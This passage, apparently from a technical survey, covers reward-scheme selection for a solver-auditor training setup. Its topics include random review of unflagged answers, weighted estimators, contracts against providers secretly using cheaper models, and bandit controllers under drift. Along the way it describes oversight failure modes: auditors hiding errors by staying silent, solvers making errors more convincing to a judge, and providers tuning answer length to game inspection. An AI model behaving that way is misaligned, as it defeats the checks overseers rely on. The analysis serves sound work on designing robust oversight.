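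Different tasks can also be related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates, with new names and numbers filled in each time. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and nominal 95% confidence intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from 12 code repositories, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks drawn at random. A principal therefore needs to know how its tasks are related to judge how precise an estimate a given number of samples will give.

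Using the same tasks for both schemes removes much of the data variance, since a hard task lowers both scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for a conventional test to detect the difference. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain can be larger for two versions of one model. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The difference was 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison with one answer per task, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

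A controller that tests profiles on one model as it trains can use the same method. In the 200-task example, if the differences between tasks cancelled completely, the standard error of the difference between two schemes would fall from 0.056 to 0.019, which is still about as large as the 0.02 difference between them. Reusing tasks also allows a profile to come out ahead because it suits those particular tasks.

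### Reviewing flagged answers and a few others

In the coding experiment, tests check every program with little effort. For work that only a person or a long debate between models can assess, Agarwal and colleagues propose a screening protocol, but they report no experiment with it. The solver either abstains or submits an answer, and the auditor flags the answer or lets it pass. A judge then reviews every flagged answer, and each unflagged one with probability ρ. The random draw happens after the answer and the auditor's decision are fixed, and its result is hidden from both models.

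Every submitted answer has at least a probability ρ of review, so an auditor cannot hide errors by staying silent. When a review exposes an error that the auditor let pass, the principal can penalise both models. Agarwal and colleagues compare this with a proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which a principal keeps a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find. Deterrence also requires a large enough gap between the solver's rewards for good and bad verdicts. If the auditor never flags, the judge is perfect, ρ is 0.05 and the solver gains 0.5 from misbehaving, that gap must exceed 10.

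The reviewed answers are not a representative sample, because they include every flagged answer and few of the others. Agarwal and colleagues correct for this by dividing the value of each reviewed answer by its probability of review:

Ŵ = (1/n) × the sum over all n submitted answers of Sᵢ × g(Fᵢ, Ẑᵢ)/π(Fᵢ).

Sᵢ is 1 if the judge reviewed answer i and 0 otherwise. Fᵢ records whether the auditor flagged the answer, Ẑᵢ is the judge's verdict, and g is the value of that combination of flag and verdict. The probability of review, π, is 1 for flagged answers and ρ for unflagged ones. At ρ = 0.05, each reviewed unflagged answer counts 20 times, because it also represents 19 unreviewed ones on average. Since Sᵢ/π(Fᵢ) averages 1, this inverse-probability-weighted estimator gives the same result, on average, as reviewing every answer.

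Suppose the solver submits 1,000 answers and the auditor flags 200, of which 150 are wrong. The judge reviews 40 of the 800 unflagged answers and finds 4 errors, so the estimated number of missed errors is 4/0.05 = 80. With the values from the table, the flagged answers contribute 150 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.3 = 60 and the unflagged ones 20 × (36 − 4) = 640. The estimated value is 700/1,000, or 0.70.

Simpler calculations can reverse the ranking of two schemes. The next table compares this auditor with one that never flags anything, assuming the solver's 1,000 answers contain 230 errors in both cases. It gives each method's average result at a 5% review rate.

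| Treatment of unreviewed answers | Vigilant auditor | Silent auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimator | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Leave them out | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Count them as correct | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Only the weighted estimator ranks the vigilant auditor higher. Leaving out unreviewed answers penalises the vigilant auditor because most of the remaining answers are ones it flagged. Counting unreviewed answers as correct favours the silent auditor because nearly all of its misses go unnoticed. A controller that used either shortcut would learn to choose reward profiles that discourage flagging. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against recording an unjudged answer as verified.

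The correction adds noise. The standard error of the estimated 80 missed errors is √(80 × 0.95/0.05), or about 39, so two standard errors either side spans almost none to nearly 160. The standard error of the value is about 0.12. A principal who knows that exactly 800 answers were unflagged can lower this to about 0.07 by averaging the reviewed ones and multiplying by 800. Both standard errors are far too large for the principal to detect a difference of 0.02 in one round.

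### Errors that remain after weighting

The weighted estimator removes the bias from selective review but not the judge's bias. Suppose the judge marks 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones as wrong. If it marks 10% of the unflagged answers as wrong, the true share of errors among them is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%, which gives about 53 missed errors instead of 80.

This correction requires the judge's error rates on the answers it reviews. Agarwal and colleagues note that a judge's accuracy on selected answers can differ from its overall accuracy and can change as the models adapt. The principal would have to estimate the error rates from answers whose correctness it knows, which adds noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Feng and colleagues for calibrating an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a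 failure rate is below a set limit.

A judge with constant error rates still ranks two schemes correctly by their share of errors, but it shrinks the measured difference to 75% of its true size, so detecting the difference takes nearly 1.8 times as many samples. The ranking becomes unreliable when the scheme affects the judge's accuracy. If one profile makes the solver's mistakes more convincing, and the judge flags only 50% of them, a solver that is wrong 10% of the time gets a bad verdict on 9.5% of its answers instead of 12.5%. The controller would register this as an improvement. Even executable tests can have this problem, since a program may pass them all but fail on an input that no test covers.

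### Paying for better evidence only where it helps

Economists have long studied when a principal should pay to verify an agent's report. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz et al., ICML 2026) applies the question to companies that buy text or code from an AI provider. The provider can secretly use a cheaper model than the customer expects. The customer first receives a free, coarse signal of quality, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a closer inspection. An earlier version of the work, *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia et al.), gives the example of compiling a program at almost no cost and then hiring a person to inspect it.

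The contract specifies which signals lead to an inspection, what the provider receives for each signal if there is no inspection, and what it receives for each inspection result. Payments cannot be negative. Knowing the contract, the provider chooses the model that maximises its expected payment minus its computing cost. The principal's value is the worth of the answers minus payments and inspection costs. "Adaptive" here means deciding whether to inspect after seeing the signal, while the contract stays fixed.

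Inspection can cost as much as the whole gain from the transaction. In an example from both papers, a good model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, while a bad model costs nothing and is worth nothing. The free signal is uninformative, but an inspection that costs 1 reveals whether the model is good. To get the good model, the customer must pay 1 to the provider and 1 for the inspection, which leaves it with no net gain.

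Random inspection can help with this problem, but without further restrictions no contract is optimal, because the customer always gains by inspecting less often and paying more when it finds the good model. For example, the customer could inspect one answer in ten and pay 10, which gives the provider the same expected payment and leaves the customer with 0.9. Inspecting one in a hundred and paying 100 leaves it with 0.99. Such contracts are also unrealistic. Saig and colleagues prove that an optimum exists again if the customer cannot commit to a probability of inspection, and so must be willing to inspect when the time comes, or if an inspection can never raise the payment. Random inspection can still help under these restrictions, but the gain may be modest. In one of their numerical examples, the expected cost falls from 6.6 with a fixed inspection rule to 6.315 without commitment, and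 to 6.375 when inspections cannot raise payments.

Finding the best contract is also computationally hard. In general, even approximating the best achievable value to within a constant factor is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Saig and colleagues give efficient algorithms for cases where the number of models or the number of evaluation results is small and fixed. They give another for the case where the customer wants the costliest model, the signal and the inspection are independent, and costlier models are more likely to produce better results.

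A test of the idea used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with comparisons against answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The customer could see for free whether an answer had at least 250 characters. An inspection cost $0.30, and an answer that beat the reference was worth $2. In the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for each long answer and inspects only short ones, paying $0.47 for those that beat the reference. The provider then uses GPT-4o, and since only 11% of that model's answers are short, inspections cost about $0.03 per answer on average. The customer's value is $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract.

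Adaptive contracts kept an advantage over non-adaptive ones when Saig and colleagues raised or lowered the inspection cost by up to a factor of five. They also redrew the prompts at random 100 times, and the adaptive contract did better in 90% of the samples, by between 1.5% and 21%. It could not do worse, because they recomputed the best contract for each sample and non-adaptive contracts are among the options, so this test does not show how a contract designed on one set of prompts performs on another. This matters because the provider has only a slight incentive to use GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o Mini. By the rounded figures in the paper, about 41 of GPT-4o's 805 answers are both short and better than the reference, compared with 31 of GPT-4o Mini's. The difference in pay is about half a cent per answer, barely more than the extra computing cost, so a small error in these estimates could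 make the provider switch models.

Saig and colleagues also modelled coding contracts, using the success rates of six OpenAI models on 500 SWE-bench issues. The customer runs a few tests and then decides whether to run more. When tests are cheap, the customer should run more only if the model passes all the initial tests. When tests cost more, the customer should run more only if the model fails all the initial tests, and when they cost more still, the customer should never run more. For one assumed price, the best design used 3 initial tests and 17 further ones. The contract cost more when test results were correlated, because related tests provide less new information.

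Designing these contracts requires knowing how often each model produces each result, which a bandit controller has to learn. The AlpacaEval contract would not help it learn this, because the customer never inspects long answers, which make up 89% of GPT-4o's output, and so would not notice if their quality fell. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could also tune a model to produce answers of whatever length pays best. A customer who was still learning could inspect 5% of the long answers at random, as in the screening protocol. That would cost about 1.3 cents per answer, a small part of the roughly 12 cents the adaptive contract gains.

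## How a bandit algorithm picks the next reward scheme

A controller can only choose from a set of reward schemes, so which schemes are in the set matters as much as the rule for choosing among them.

### Writing the menu

Agarwal and colleagues wrote their menu of eight profiles by hand. The default profile has twelve numbers, four for the solver and eight for the auditor, and each other profile changes one to six of them. The last column below shows how likely the solver must be to answer correctly before an attempt earns more, on average, than abstaining, assuming the auditor never flags anything.

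| Profile | Main changes from the default | Attempt pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 0% |
| Medium abstention | Solver's reward for abstaining rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 11% |
| High abstention | Solver's reward for abstaining rises from 0.1 to 0.55 | 50% |
| Strict solver | Penalty for a caught error rises from 1 to 1.8; reward for a missed error falls from 0.1 to −0.2 | 25% |
| Lenient solver | Penalty for a caught error falls from 1 to 0.4; reward for a missed error rises from 0.1 to 0.35 | 0% |
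| Audit-seeking | Auditor's reward for a catch rises from 1 to 1.7; its penalty for a false positive falls from 1 to 0.55 | 0% |
| False-positive-averse | Auditor's reward for a catch falls from 1 to 0.75; its penalty for a false positive rises from 1 to 1.7 | 0% |
| Silent-failure penalty | Solver's reward for a missed error falls from 0.1 to −0.55; auditor's penalty for missing it rises from 0.15 to 1.25 | 42% |

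In half of these profiles, a solver loses nothing by guessing if the auditor stays silent. No profile on the menu combines a high reward for abstaining with a high reward for catches, so the controller can never select that combination. Covering every combination is impractical, because even three levels for each of the twelve numbers would give 531,441 profiles.

Software can also write the candidates. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots as Python code and discarded those that did not run. A function that runs can still be useless as a reward, so the initial set may contain no good candidates. The team therefore used the results of earlier candidates to generate new ones during the search.

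A longer menu is more likely to contain a good scheme, but the benefit shrinks with each addition. If the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution, the best of 8 is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 96 is about 2.5 above. Meanwhile, the loss from searching keeps growing. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) proves that for any algorithm there are payoffs between 0 and 1 that cause an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20, where K is the number of arms, T is the number of rounds, and K is no larger than T. Quadrupling the number of arms therefore doubles this lower bound.

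Zhang and colleagues got their best results with 8 candidates and as much training as possible. They also tried sets of 48 and 96 candidates on one walking task, with enough computing for 15 full training runs. An equal split would give each of 96 candidates only 16% of a full run. EXP3, which explores heavily, used too much of the training on poor candidates, while greedier algorithms did well or badly depending on luck. A controller that balances the candidates' estimated regrets was the most consistent.

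### Three rules for choosing

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1, named after the "upper confidence bound" it calculates for each arm. It tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest score,

x̄ₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ),

where x̄ₐ is the arm's average payoff so far, nₐ is the number of times the controller has tried it, and t is the total number of trials. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the controller tries the arm and grows slowly while the controller tries others, so the controller never abandons an arm for good.

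UCB1 assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a principal value between −1 and 1 must be rescaled first. It also assumes that each arm's mean payoff stays constant, regardless of what has happened before. Under these assumptions, an arm's true mean exceeds its score with a probability of at most t⁻⁴. The controller picks an arm whose mean is Δ below the best arm's only if one of the two arms' estimates is badly wrong or the inferior arm's bonus is still more than Δ/2. After 8 ln T/Δ² trials of the inferior arm, its bonus is at most Δ/2. Each trial loses Δ on average, so each inferior arm adds about 8 ln T/Δ to the regret, plus a small constant.

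This bound becomes very large when Δ is small, but the actual regret does not, because choosing a slightly worse arm adds little regret. *bandit theory part i* (2016) explains that the worst case is a gap of order 1/√T, which is just small enough to go undetected for most of the run. The unavoidable regret is then of order √(KT).

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933, and Slivkins calls it the first bandit algorithm in the literature. It picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues use, the controller draws a random score for each arm from a normal distribution with mean x̄ₐ and standard deviation σ/√(nₐ + 1), and picks the arm with the highest score. The scores of an arm with few trials vary widely, so the controller sometimes picks that arm even when its average is low.

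Thompson sampling starts from assumed beliefs about the arms, but its guarantees hold even if those beliefs are wrong. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved a worst-case regret bound of order √(KT ln T) for arms with fixed payoff distributions between 0 and 1. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* improves this to √(KT ln K) for the version with normal distributions and shows that this version can do no better. *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) establishes the same rate when results arrive in only order K ln T batches. This helps a principal who can test several schemes at once on separate agents.

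EXP3, which Auer and colleagues introduced in their work on nonstochastic bandits, doesn't assume that an arm has a stable value. Each arm can have any sequence of payoffs between 0 and 1, as long as the sequence is fixed in advance. The controller gives every arm a weight wₐ, starting at 1, and picks arm a with probability

pₐ = (1 − γ)wₐ/(sum of all weights) + γ/K.

The second term guarantees that the controller keeps trying every arm. After a payoff x, it multiplies the chosen arm's weight by exp(γx/(pₐK)). Dividing by pₐ corrects for how rarely the controller tries each arm, just as the screening protocol's estimator corrects for rare reviews.

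| Algorithm | Assumption about payoffs | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | Constant mean for each arm | Order √(KT ln T) |
| Gaussian Thompson sampling | Fixed distribution for each arm | Order √(KT ln K) |
| EXP3 | Any sequence fixed in advance | At most 2.63√(KT ln K) |

None of these guarantees is informative for a run as short as the main coding experiment, which had 8 profiles and 80 rounds. For a difference in principal value of 0.02, or 0.01 after rescaling, UCB1's bound on the number of trials of an inferior profile is about 350,000. EXP3's bound on regret is 96, but regret over 80 rounds cannot exceed 80 anyway. For Thompson sampling with normal distributions, *Efficient and Adaptive Posterior Sampling Algorithms for Bandits* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that an earlier bound based on the gaps between arms is uninformative below 288e⁶⁴ rounds, or roughly 2 × 10³⁰.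 The paper reduces the coefficient of that bound's leading term to 1,270, which is still far too large to help here. Algorithms usually do much better than these bounds, but the case for using a bandit in a short run has to come from experiments.

Training also violates the assumptions because the models retain what they learned under earlier profiles. As a result, a profile's mean payoff isn't constant, and its payoffs aren't fixed in advance.

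EXP3's limit on regret also applies only to the average over the controller's random choices. Auer and colleagues warn that regret in a single run might be as large as order T^(3/4). Their variant, EXP3.P, adds a confidence bonus and keeps regret near the usual rate with high probability. A developer who can do only one training run would have reason to prefer EXP3.P.

### One choice by hand

Suppose a controller has tried three schemes, A, B and C, 12 times in total. Agarwal and colleagues use a version of UCB1 in which the score is x̄ₐ + α√(ln(t + 1)/nₐ), where α is an adjustable scale. The table uses α = 1 for UCB1 and σ = 0.65 for Thompson sampling.

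| Scheme | Average value | Trials | UCB1 score | Standard deviation of Thompson draw | Chance that Thompson sampling picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 39% |
| B | 0.25 | 3 | 1.17 | 0.33 | 35% |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 1.70 | 0.46 | 26% |

For scheme A, the UCB1 score is 0.30 + √((ln 13)/8) = 0.30 + 0.57 = 0.87. UCB1 picks C, the scheme with the lowest average, because one trial gives little information about it. Thompson sampling favours A slightly but could pick any of the three. We can't work out EXP3's choice from the table, because its weights also depend on the probability with which the controller picked each scheme.

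The choice depends heavily on the exploration scale. With the same 12 trials, UCB1 picks A if α is below about 0.14, B if α is between 0.14 and 0.22, and C if α is higher. The scale should match the measurement noise. In the earlier example, with 200 tasks and eight answers each, the standard error of a measured value was 0.04. If σ were 0.04 instead of 0.65, Thompson sampling would pick A about 98% of the time.

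Theory supports this matching. For normally distributed payoffs with variance V, *Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) proves a worst-case regret bound of order √(VKT ln K), so halving the standard deviation halves the bound. But principals rarely know the variance in advance, and *Only Pay for What Is Uncertain* (2023) reports little work on Thompson sampling that learns it. For UCB1, Auer and colleagues tested a version that estimates each arm's variance and reduces the bonus when the variance is low. It did substantially better than the original in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

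Setting the scale too low is also risky. When Auer and colleagues tuned their algorithms, too little exploration made regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the controller could settle permanently on an inferior arm. With too much exploration, regret still grew logarithmically, but with a large constant factor.

In the main coding run, the scale was far larger than the differences between arms. Agarwal and colleagues list the scale as 0.55 in their training settings but as 0.65 in their description of the algorithm. They also discount old observations, so even a profile with many trials keeps a low effective count. With the scale at 0.55, the final standard deviations of the random scores were between 0.32 and 0.49, at least 18 times the 0.0174 gap between the highest and lowest estimates.

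The controller therefore rotated, in effect, through the menu, using each profile between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds. Counts this even would be unusual if it had picked profiles at random. They are even because a neglected profile gets more variable scores, so the controller tends to pick it again soon.

Rotating among profiles can still change what the models learn, because frequent switching trains them on roughly the average of the profiles. Weighted by how often the controller used each profile, the solver's average reward was 0.17 for abstaining and 0.02 for an error that the auditor missed. With these averages, if the auditor flags nothing, attempting a task would earn more expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of success is above 16%, whereas under the default profile it always does. The experiment's baselines include neither a fixed profile with these average rewards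 nor a controller that picks profiles at random. Either would show how much of the result depends on the bandit algorithm.

### Using context

The rules so far use only past payoffs. A principal often also knows something about the current situation, such as how many errors the auditor is missing, and a contextual bandit can use this information to choose a scheme.

LinUCB is a contextual version of the upper-confidence approach. It describes the situation with a list of numbers c and predicts each arm's payoff as a weighted sum of them, c·θₐ. It then picks the arm with the highest value of

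c·θₐ + α√(cᵀAₐ⁻¹c).

The matrix Aₐ records the situations in which the controller has tried arm a. It starts as the identity matrix, and the controller adds ccᵀ after each trial of the arm, so the bonus shrinks most for situations like those in which it has already tried the arm. The weights are θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ, where bₐ is the sum of each payoff times its context. If the context is always 1, Aₐ is nₐ + 1 and the bonus is α/√(nₐ + 1), which has the same form as the standard deviation in Thompson sampling.

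In an invented example, s is the current share of silent failures, and the controller has learned to predict a value of 0.30 − 0.8s for the default profile and 0.22 − 0.2s for the profile that penalises silent failures. If the bonuses are equal, the controller uses the default profile when s is below about 13% and the other profile when s is above that. A bandit without context would have to use whichever profile is better on average.

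Nguyen and colleagues use LinUCB to choose one reward model per batch of prompts, because loading a different one for every prompt would be slow. Their context is the average of the prompts' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. The controller can thus learn that one reward model suits mathematics and another suits stories. LinUCB assumes that payoffs depend linearly on the context, and for each arm it must learn a separate weight for every number in the context. Embeddings typically contain thousands of numbers. A controller with 80 rounds and eight profiles has about ten trials per profile, so it could learn from two or three summary statistics but not from an embedding.

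EXP4, a contextual version of EXP3, avoids the linear assumption by using "experts", which can be any rules that turn the current situation into a probability for each arm. One expert might select the silent-failure penalty whenever silent failures exceed 10%, and another might select the lenient profile when the solver abstains too often. Agarwal and colleagues suggest experts of this kind. The controller averages the experts' probabilities, giving more weight to experts whose choices have worked well.

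The regret of EXP4 relative to the best of N experts is of order √(KT ln N), so it grows slowly as experts are added. If the controller instead treated each expert as a separate arm, the regret would be of order √(NT ln N), which is about 11 times as large with K = 8 profiles and N = 1,000 experts. However, a set of experts has the same limitation as a menu of schemes.

### Comparing the algorithms in simulation

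Agarwal and colleagues compared several bandit controllers in a toy version of the solver-auditor game before training language models. The solver and the auditor are small neural networks, and tasks are easy, medium or hard. Both networks see only a noisy estimate of the solver's chance of success. After they act, the simulation randomly determines whether the answer was correct, with a probability that depends on the task's true difficulty. It then updates both networks according to the current reward profile.

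After each batch of these rounds, the simulation freezes the networks and runs another batch to estimate principal value for the controller. All the controllers eventually reached a similar value, and Thompson sampling reached it first. Agarwal and colleagues chose it for the coding experiment partly for its speed and partly because it had done well against UCB algorithms in others' earlier work.

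The simulation gives only weak support for that choice. The networks keep their weights when the profile changes, so some of the improvement might have occurred under any controller. A high score also doesn't require a cautious solver, because the simulation uses the same table of values, in which a caught error is worth more than an abstention. If both networks knew the chance of success exactly, abstaining would be best for the principal only when that chance was between 0.50 and 0.55.

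Zhang and colleagues found a different ranking in robot training with menus of up to 16 rewards. The regret-balancing controller came first and EXP3 second, ahead of UCB, explore-then-commit and ε-greedy. Explore-then-commit tests every candidate for a set time and then keeps the best, while ε-greedy usually picks the current leader and occasionally a random candidate. Zhang and colleagues explain that a reward that helps a robot early in training may not help it most in the end. An algorithm that commits quickly does well when early results predict later ones, but otherwise tends to keep using a poor reward.

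### Earning during the search or choosing well at the end

Regret counts every round equally, which suits a requester who pays for each page and uses each page. For a developer who tests reward schemes in small, cheap runs before one large run, losses during the tests matter little compared with picking the right scheme at the end. Researchers call this problem best-arm identification.

The two goals require different experiments. Suppose two schemes differ in value by 0.05, a single measurement has a standard error of 0.2, and the principal can run 100 trials. An algorithm that minimises regret might use the better scheme 90 times and the worse one 10 times. Its regret would be 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, but the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.067, and the worse scheme would have the higher average about 23% of the time. With 50 trials each, regret rises to 2.5,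 but the standard error falls to 0.04 and the chance of a wrong choice falls to 11%. With more than two schemes, the principal should drop the clearly inferior ones and divide the remaining trials among the close contenders.

Zhang and colleagues are close to this second goal. They train a separate policy for each reward function and return the best one, so a bad reward function wastes compute but does not harm the policy they return.

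Neither goal quite fits the coding experiment, where the principal wants good final models. Their quality depends on the whole sequence of profiles, because the same pair of models passes through every profile and a bad profile can leave lasting effects. At the end, the principal keeps the models and has no further use for the profile unless it plans another run.

### Searching over continuous rewards

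A principal can also adjust the reward values directly instead of choosing from a menu. Agarwal and colleagues note that zeroth-order methods, which estimate a gradient from measured values alone, would extend their procedure to continuous rewards, but they did not use one in the coding experiment.

Let r be the current list of d rewards. The principal picks a random direction u of length 1 and a small distance δ, and measures the value at r + δu and at r − δu. The gradient estimate is

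g = d × [Ŵ(r + δu) − Ŵ(r − δu)]/(2δ) × u.

If the first measurement is higher, the principal moves the rewards along u. Otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. A single estimate reflects only the slope along u, but when δ is small, estimates over many random directions average to the true gradient.

Noise increases the number of trials this method needs. Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 0.04, δ is 0.1, and value rises by 0.1 per unit along u. The true difference between the two measurements is 0.02, but its standard error is 0.057. The principal would need about eight pairs of trials to make the standard error as small as the difference. Measuring the slope separately for each of the twelve rewards in the coding experiment takes 24 trials even without repeats, so 80 rounds would allow three steps. A larger δ makes the difference easier to detect, but the result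 then reflects the slope at the current rewards less closely.

In a training run, the principal would also have to copy the models and train each copy under one of the two reward lists. If it tried the lists one after the other on the same models, the difference in results would include the effect of whatever the models had learned in between.

The method also assumes that value changes smoothly with the rewards, which may not hold in the solver-auditor game. In the earlier example with a noisy judge, raising the catch reward past about 3.6 moves the equilibrium from auditing about half of all answers to auditing every one. Near such a jump, a measured difference is a poor guide to which small change would help. Even where value is smooth, the search finds a local optimum, which may not be the best scheme overall. A menu can include very different schemes, so a principal with enough trials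 could use a bandit to choose a starting scheme and then adjust its rewards by perturbation.

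## Drift: how long to hold a scheme and how fast to forget

A scheme's value can drift because a model in training keeps what it has learned. The model may get better or worse at its task under any scheme, and each scheme also changes the weights in its own way, so the next scheme starts from different weights.

Suppose that scheme A would eventually bring the principal value to 0.30 and scheme B to 0.20, and that each round of training closes half of the remaining gap. A controller measures 0.25 whether it tries B after a long spell of A or A after a long spell of B. If it alternates every round, the readings settle at 0.267 for A and 0.233 for B, so the measured difference is a third of the true one. Holding each scheme for three rounds before measuring raises the measured difference to 78% of the true one, but each reading then requires three times as much training.

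A general trend adds another error. If the value rises by 0.005 per round under every scheme, a scheme last tried 20 rounds ago looks 0.10 worse than an identical one tried now.

### Forgetting old results

Discounting reduces the effect of a trend by giving old readings less weight. Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, applied it to Thompson sampling for payoffs that are either success or failure. Agarwal and colleagues use a version with normal distributions. For each scheme a, the controller keeps a discounted total of values, Sₐ, and a discounted count of trials, Nₐ. It tries every scheme once and then repeats four steps:

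1. Draw a score for each scheme from a normal distribution with mean Sₐ/Nₐ and standard deviation σ/√(Nₐ + 1).
2. Apply the scheme with the highest score, let the agents train, and measure the value y.
3. Multiply every Sₐ and Nₐ by the discount γ.
4. Add y to the chosen scheme's total and 1 to its count.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a scheme scored 0.10 ten rounds ago and 0.30 just now. The old score has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the discounted mean is 0.25 instead of the plain average of 0.20. If the controller then doesn't use the scheme for ten rounds, the total and the count shrink by the same factor and the mean stays at 0.25. The count falls from 1.35 to 0.47, which makes the scheme's random scores more variable and another trial more likely.

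With this discount, a reading loses half its weight in about 6.6 rounds. The total count across all schemes approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 effective trials, an average of 1.25 for each of eight schemes. Even if the controller applied one scheme in every round, that scheme's count would be only 10, and its random scores would still vary far more than the profiles' final estimates differed in the main coding run. The controller therefore could not have settled on one profile, however long that run had lasted.

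Discounting also doesn't update the mean of a scheme that the controller has stopped trying. In the main coding run, the profile with a medium reward for abstention ended with a discounted count of 0.26. Each trial adds 1 to the count, so the controller must have last tried this profile at least 13 rounds before the end. The profile also had the lowest estimate of the eight, but if the models were still improving, that may be only because its readings were old.

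An earlier method discounted only the arm that the controller had just tried. Raj and Kalyani explain that if the leading arm stays the same, such a controller has little reason to retry a formerly poor arm, so it can miss that this arm has become the best. Their method avoids this by discounting every arm, but they proved no regret bound for it.

Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved a bound for normal distributions on regret measured against the best arm in each round. If abrupt changes divide T rounds into B stable phases, and the best arm always leads by some fixed margin, a discount factor of 1 − √(B/T) keeps regret to order √(TB), up to logarithmic factors. For gradual change, they also need limits on how fast the arms' means move and how often two arms come close together.

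For 80 rounds, the formula gives a discount of 0.89 with a single phase, meaning nothing changes. With ten phases it gives 0.65, which leaves fewer than three effective trials across all eight schemes. The formula is only a rough guide for such a short run, because the bound behind it contains the constant e²⁵, about 72 billion.

### Sliding windows and rising payoffs

A sliding window gives full weight to every reading from the last τ rounds and ignores older ones. With a window of ten rounds, a controller that picked among eight schemes at random would typically have no readings for about two of them.

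*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that UCB with either a discount or a window comes close to the best possible rate of regret when payoffs change abruptly. It also shows that any algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically in a stable environment must have regret of at least order T/log T under abrupt changes. Without forgetting, such an algorithm rarely retries arms that once looked poor, so it can take a very long time to detect that one has improved.

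Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) study this delay in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 for the first half of the run and 1 afterwards. After n rewards of 0, the second arm must give n rewards of 1 before its average reaches 0.5. Averaging only the rewards in a recent window limits the delay, but a short window makes the controller keep relearning which arm is better, and a long one retains outdated readings. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that sliding-window UCB has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3) for every window length, even with at most one change. EXP3.S, a variant of EXP3 by Auer and colleagues, achieves regret close to order √T on the same class of problems.

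However, the worst case isn't typical. According to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), sliding-window UCB did slightly better than discounted UCB in experiments with changing payoffs, and both had much lower regret than EXP3-type algorithms.

*Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger assumption that an arm's payoff follows a learning curve, never falling and with gains that shrink over time. A "rested" arm improves only when the controller uses it, while a "restless" arm improves as time passes, whether or not it is used. If all arms are rested, the best policy is to use only the arm with the highest total payoff over the whole run, but that arm is hard to identify before its payoff has risen.

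For rested arms without noise, Metelli and colleagues estimate what an arm's payoff could be by now if the controller had used it in every round. They take its latest payoff and add its latest gain once for each round spent on other arms. Suppose that in round 20, the controller has tried scheme A 14 times, with a latest payoff of 0.50 and a latest gain of 0.002. It has tried scheme B 5 times, with a latest payoff of 0.30 and a latest gain of 0.03. The estimates are 0.50 + 6 × 0.002 = 0.512 for A and 0.30 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.75 for B, so the controller picks B. Since gains only shrink, the estimate can be too high but never too low.

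Measurement noise makes this projection unreliable. If each reading has a standard error of 0.04, the latest gain has a standard error of 0.057, and multiplying the gain by 15 raises the error to 0.85. Algorithms for noisy payoffs have to average over many trials.

| Method | Assumed pattern of change | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Thompson sampling | Abrupt changes, with a fixed lead for the best arm | Order √(TB), apart from logarithms |
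| Sliding-window UCB | At most one abrupt change, with leads of any size | At least order T^(2/3) in the worst case |
| Rising-bandit algorithms | Payoffs that never fall and gains that shrink | Order T^(2/3) under some conditions, apart from logarithms |

Training may not bring steady improvement. In the solver-auditor game, alignment can improve for a while and then decline because the auditor has stopped checking. A scheme might also look useless for a long time and then suddenly start to work. Metelli and colleagues prove that in a rested bandit whose gains need not shrink, every algorithm can suffer regret proportional to the length of the run.

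### One agent or one for each scheme

Zhang and colleagues train a separate policy for each reward function, so the arms are rested, meaning that a trial of one leaves the others unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues use one solver-auditor pair for all profiles, so each trial affects every other profile.

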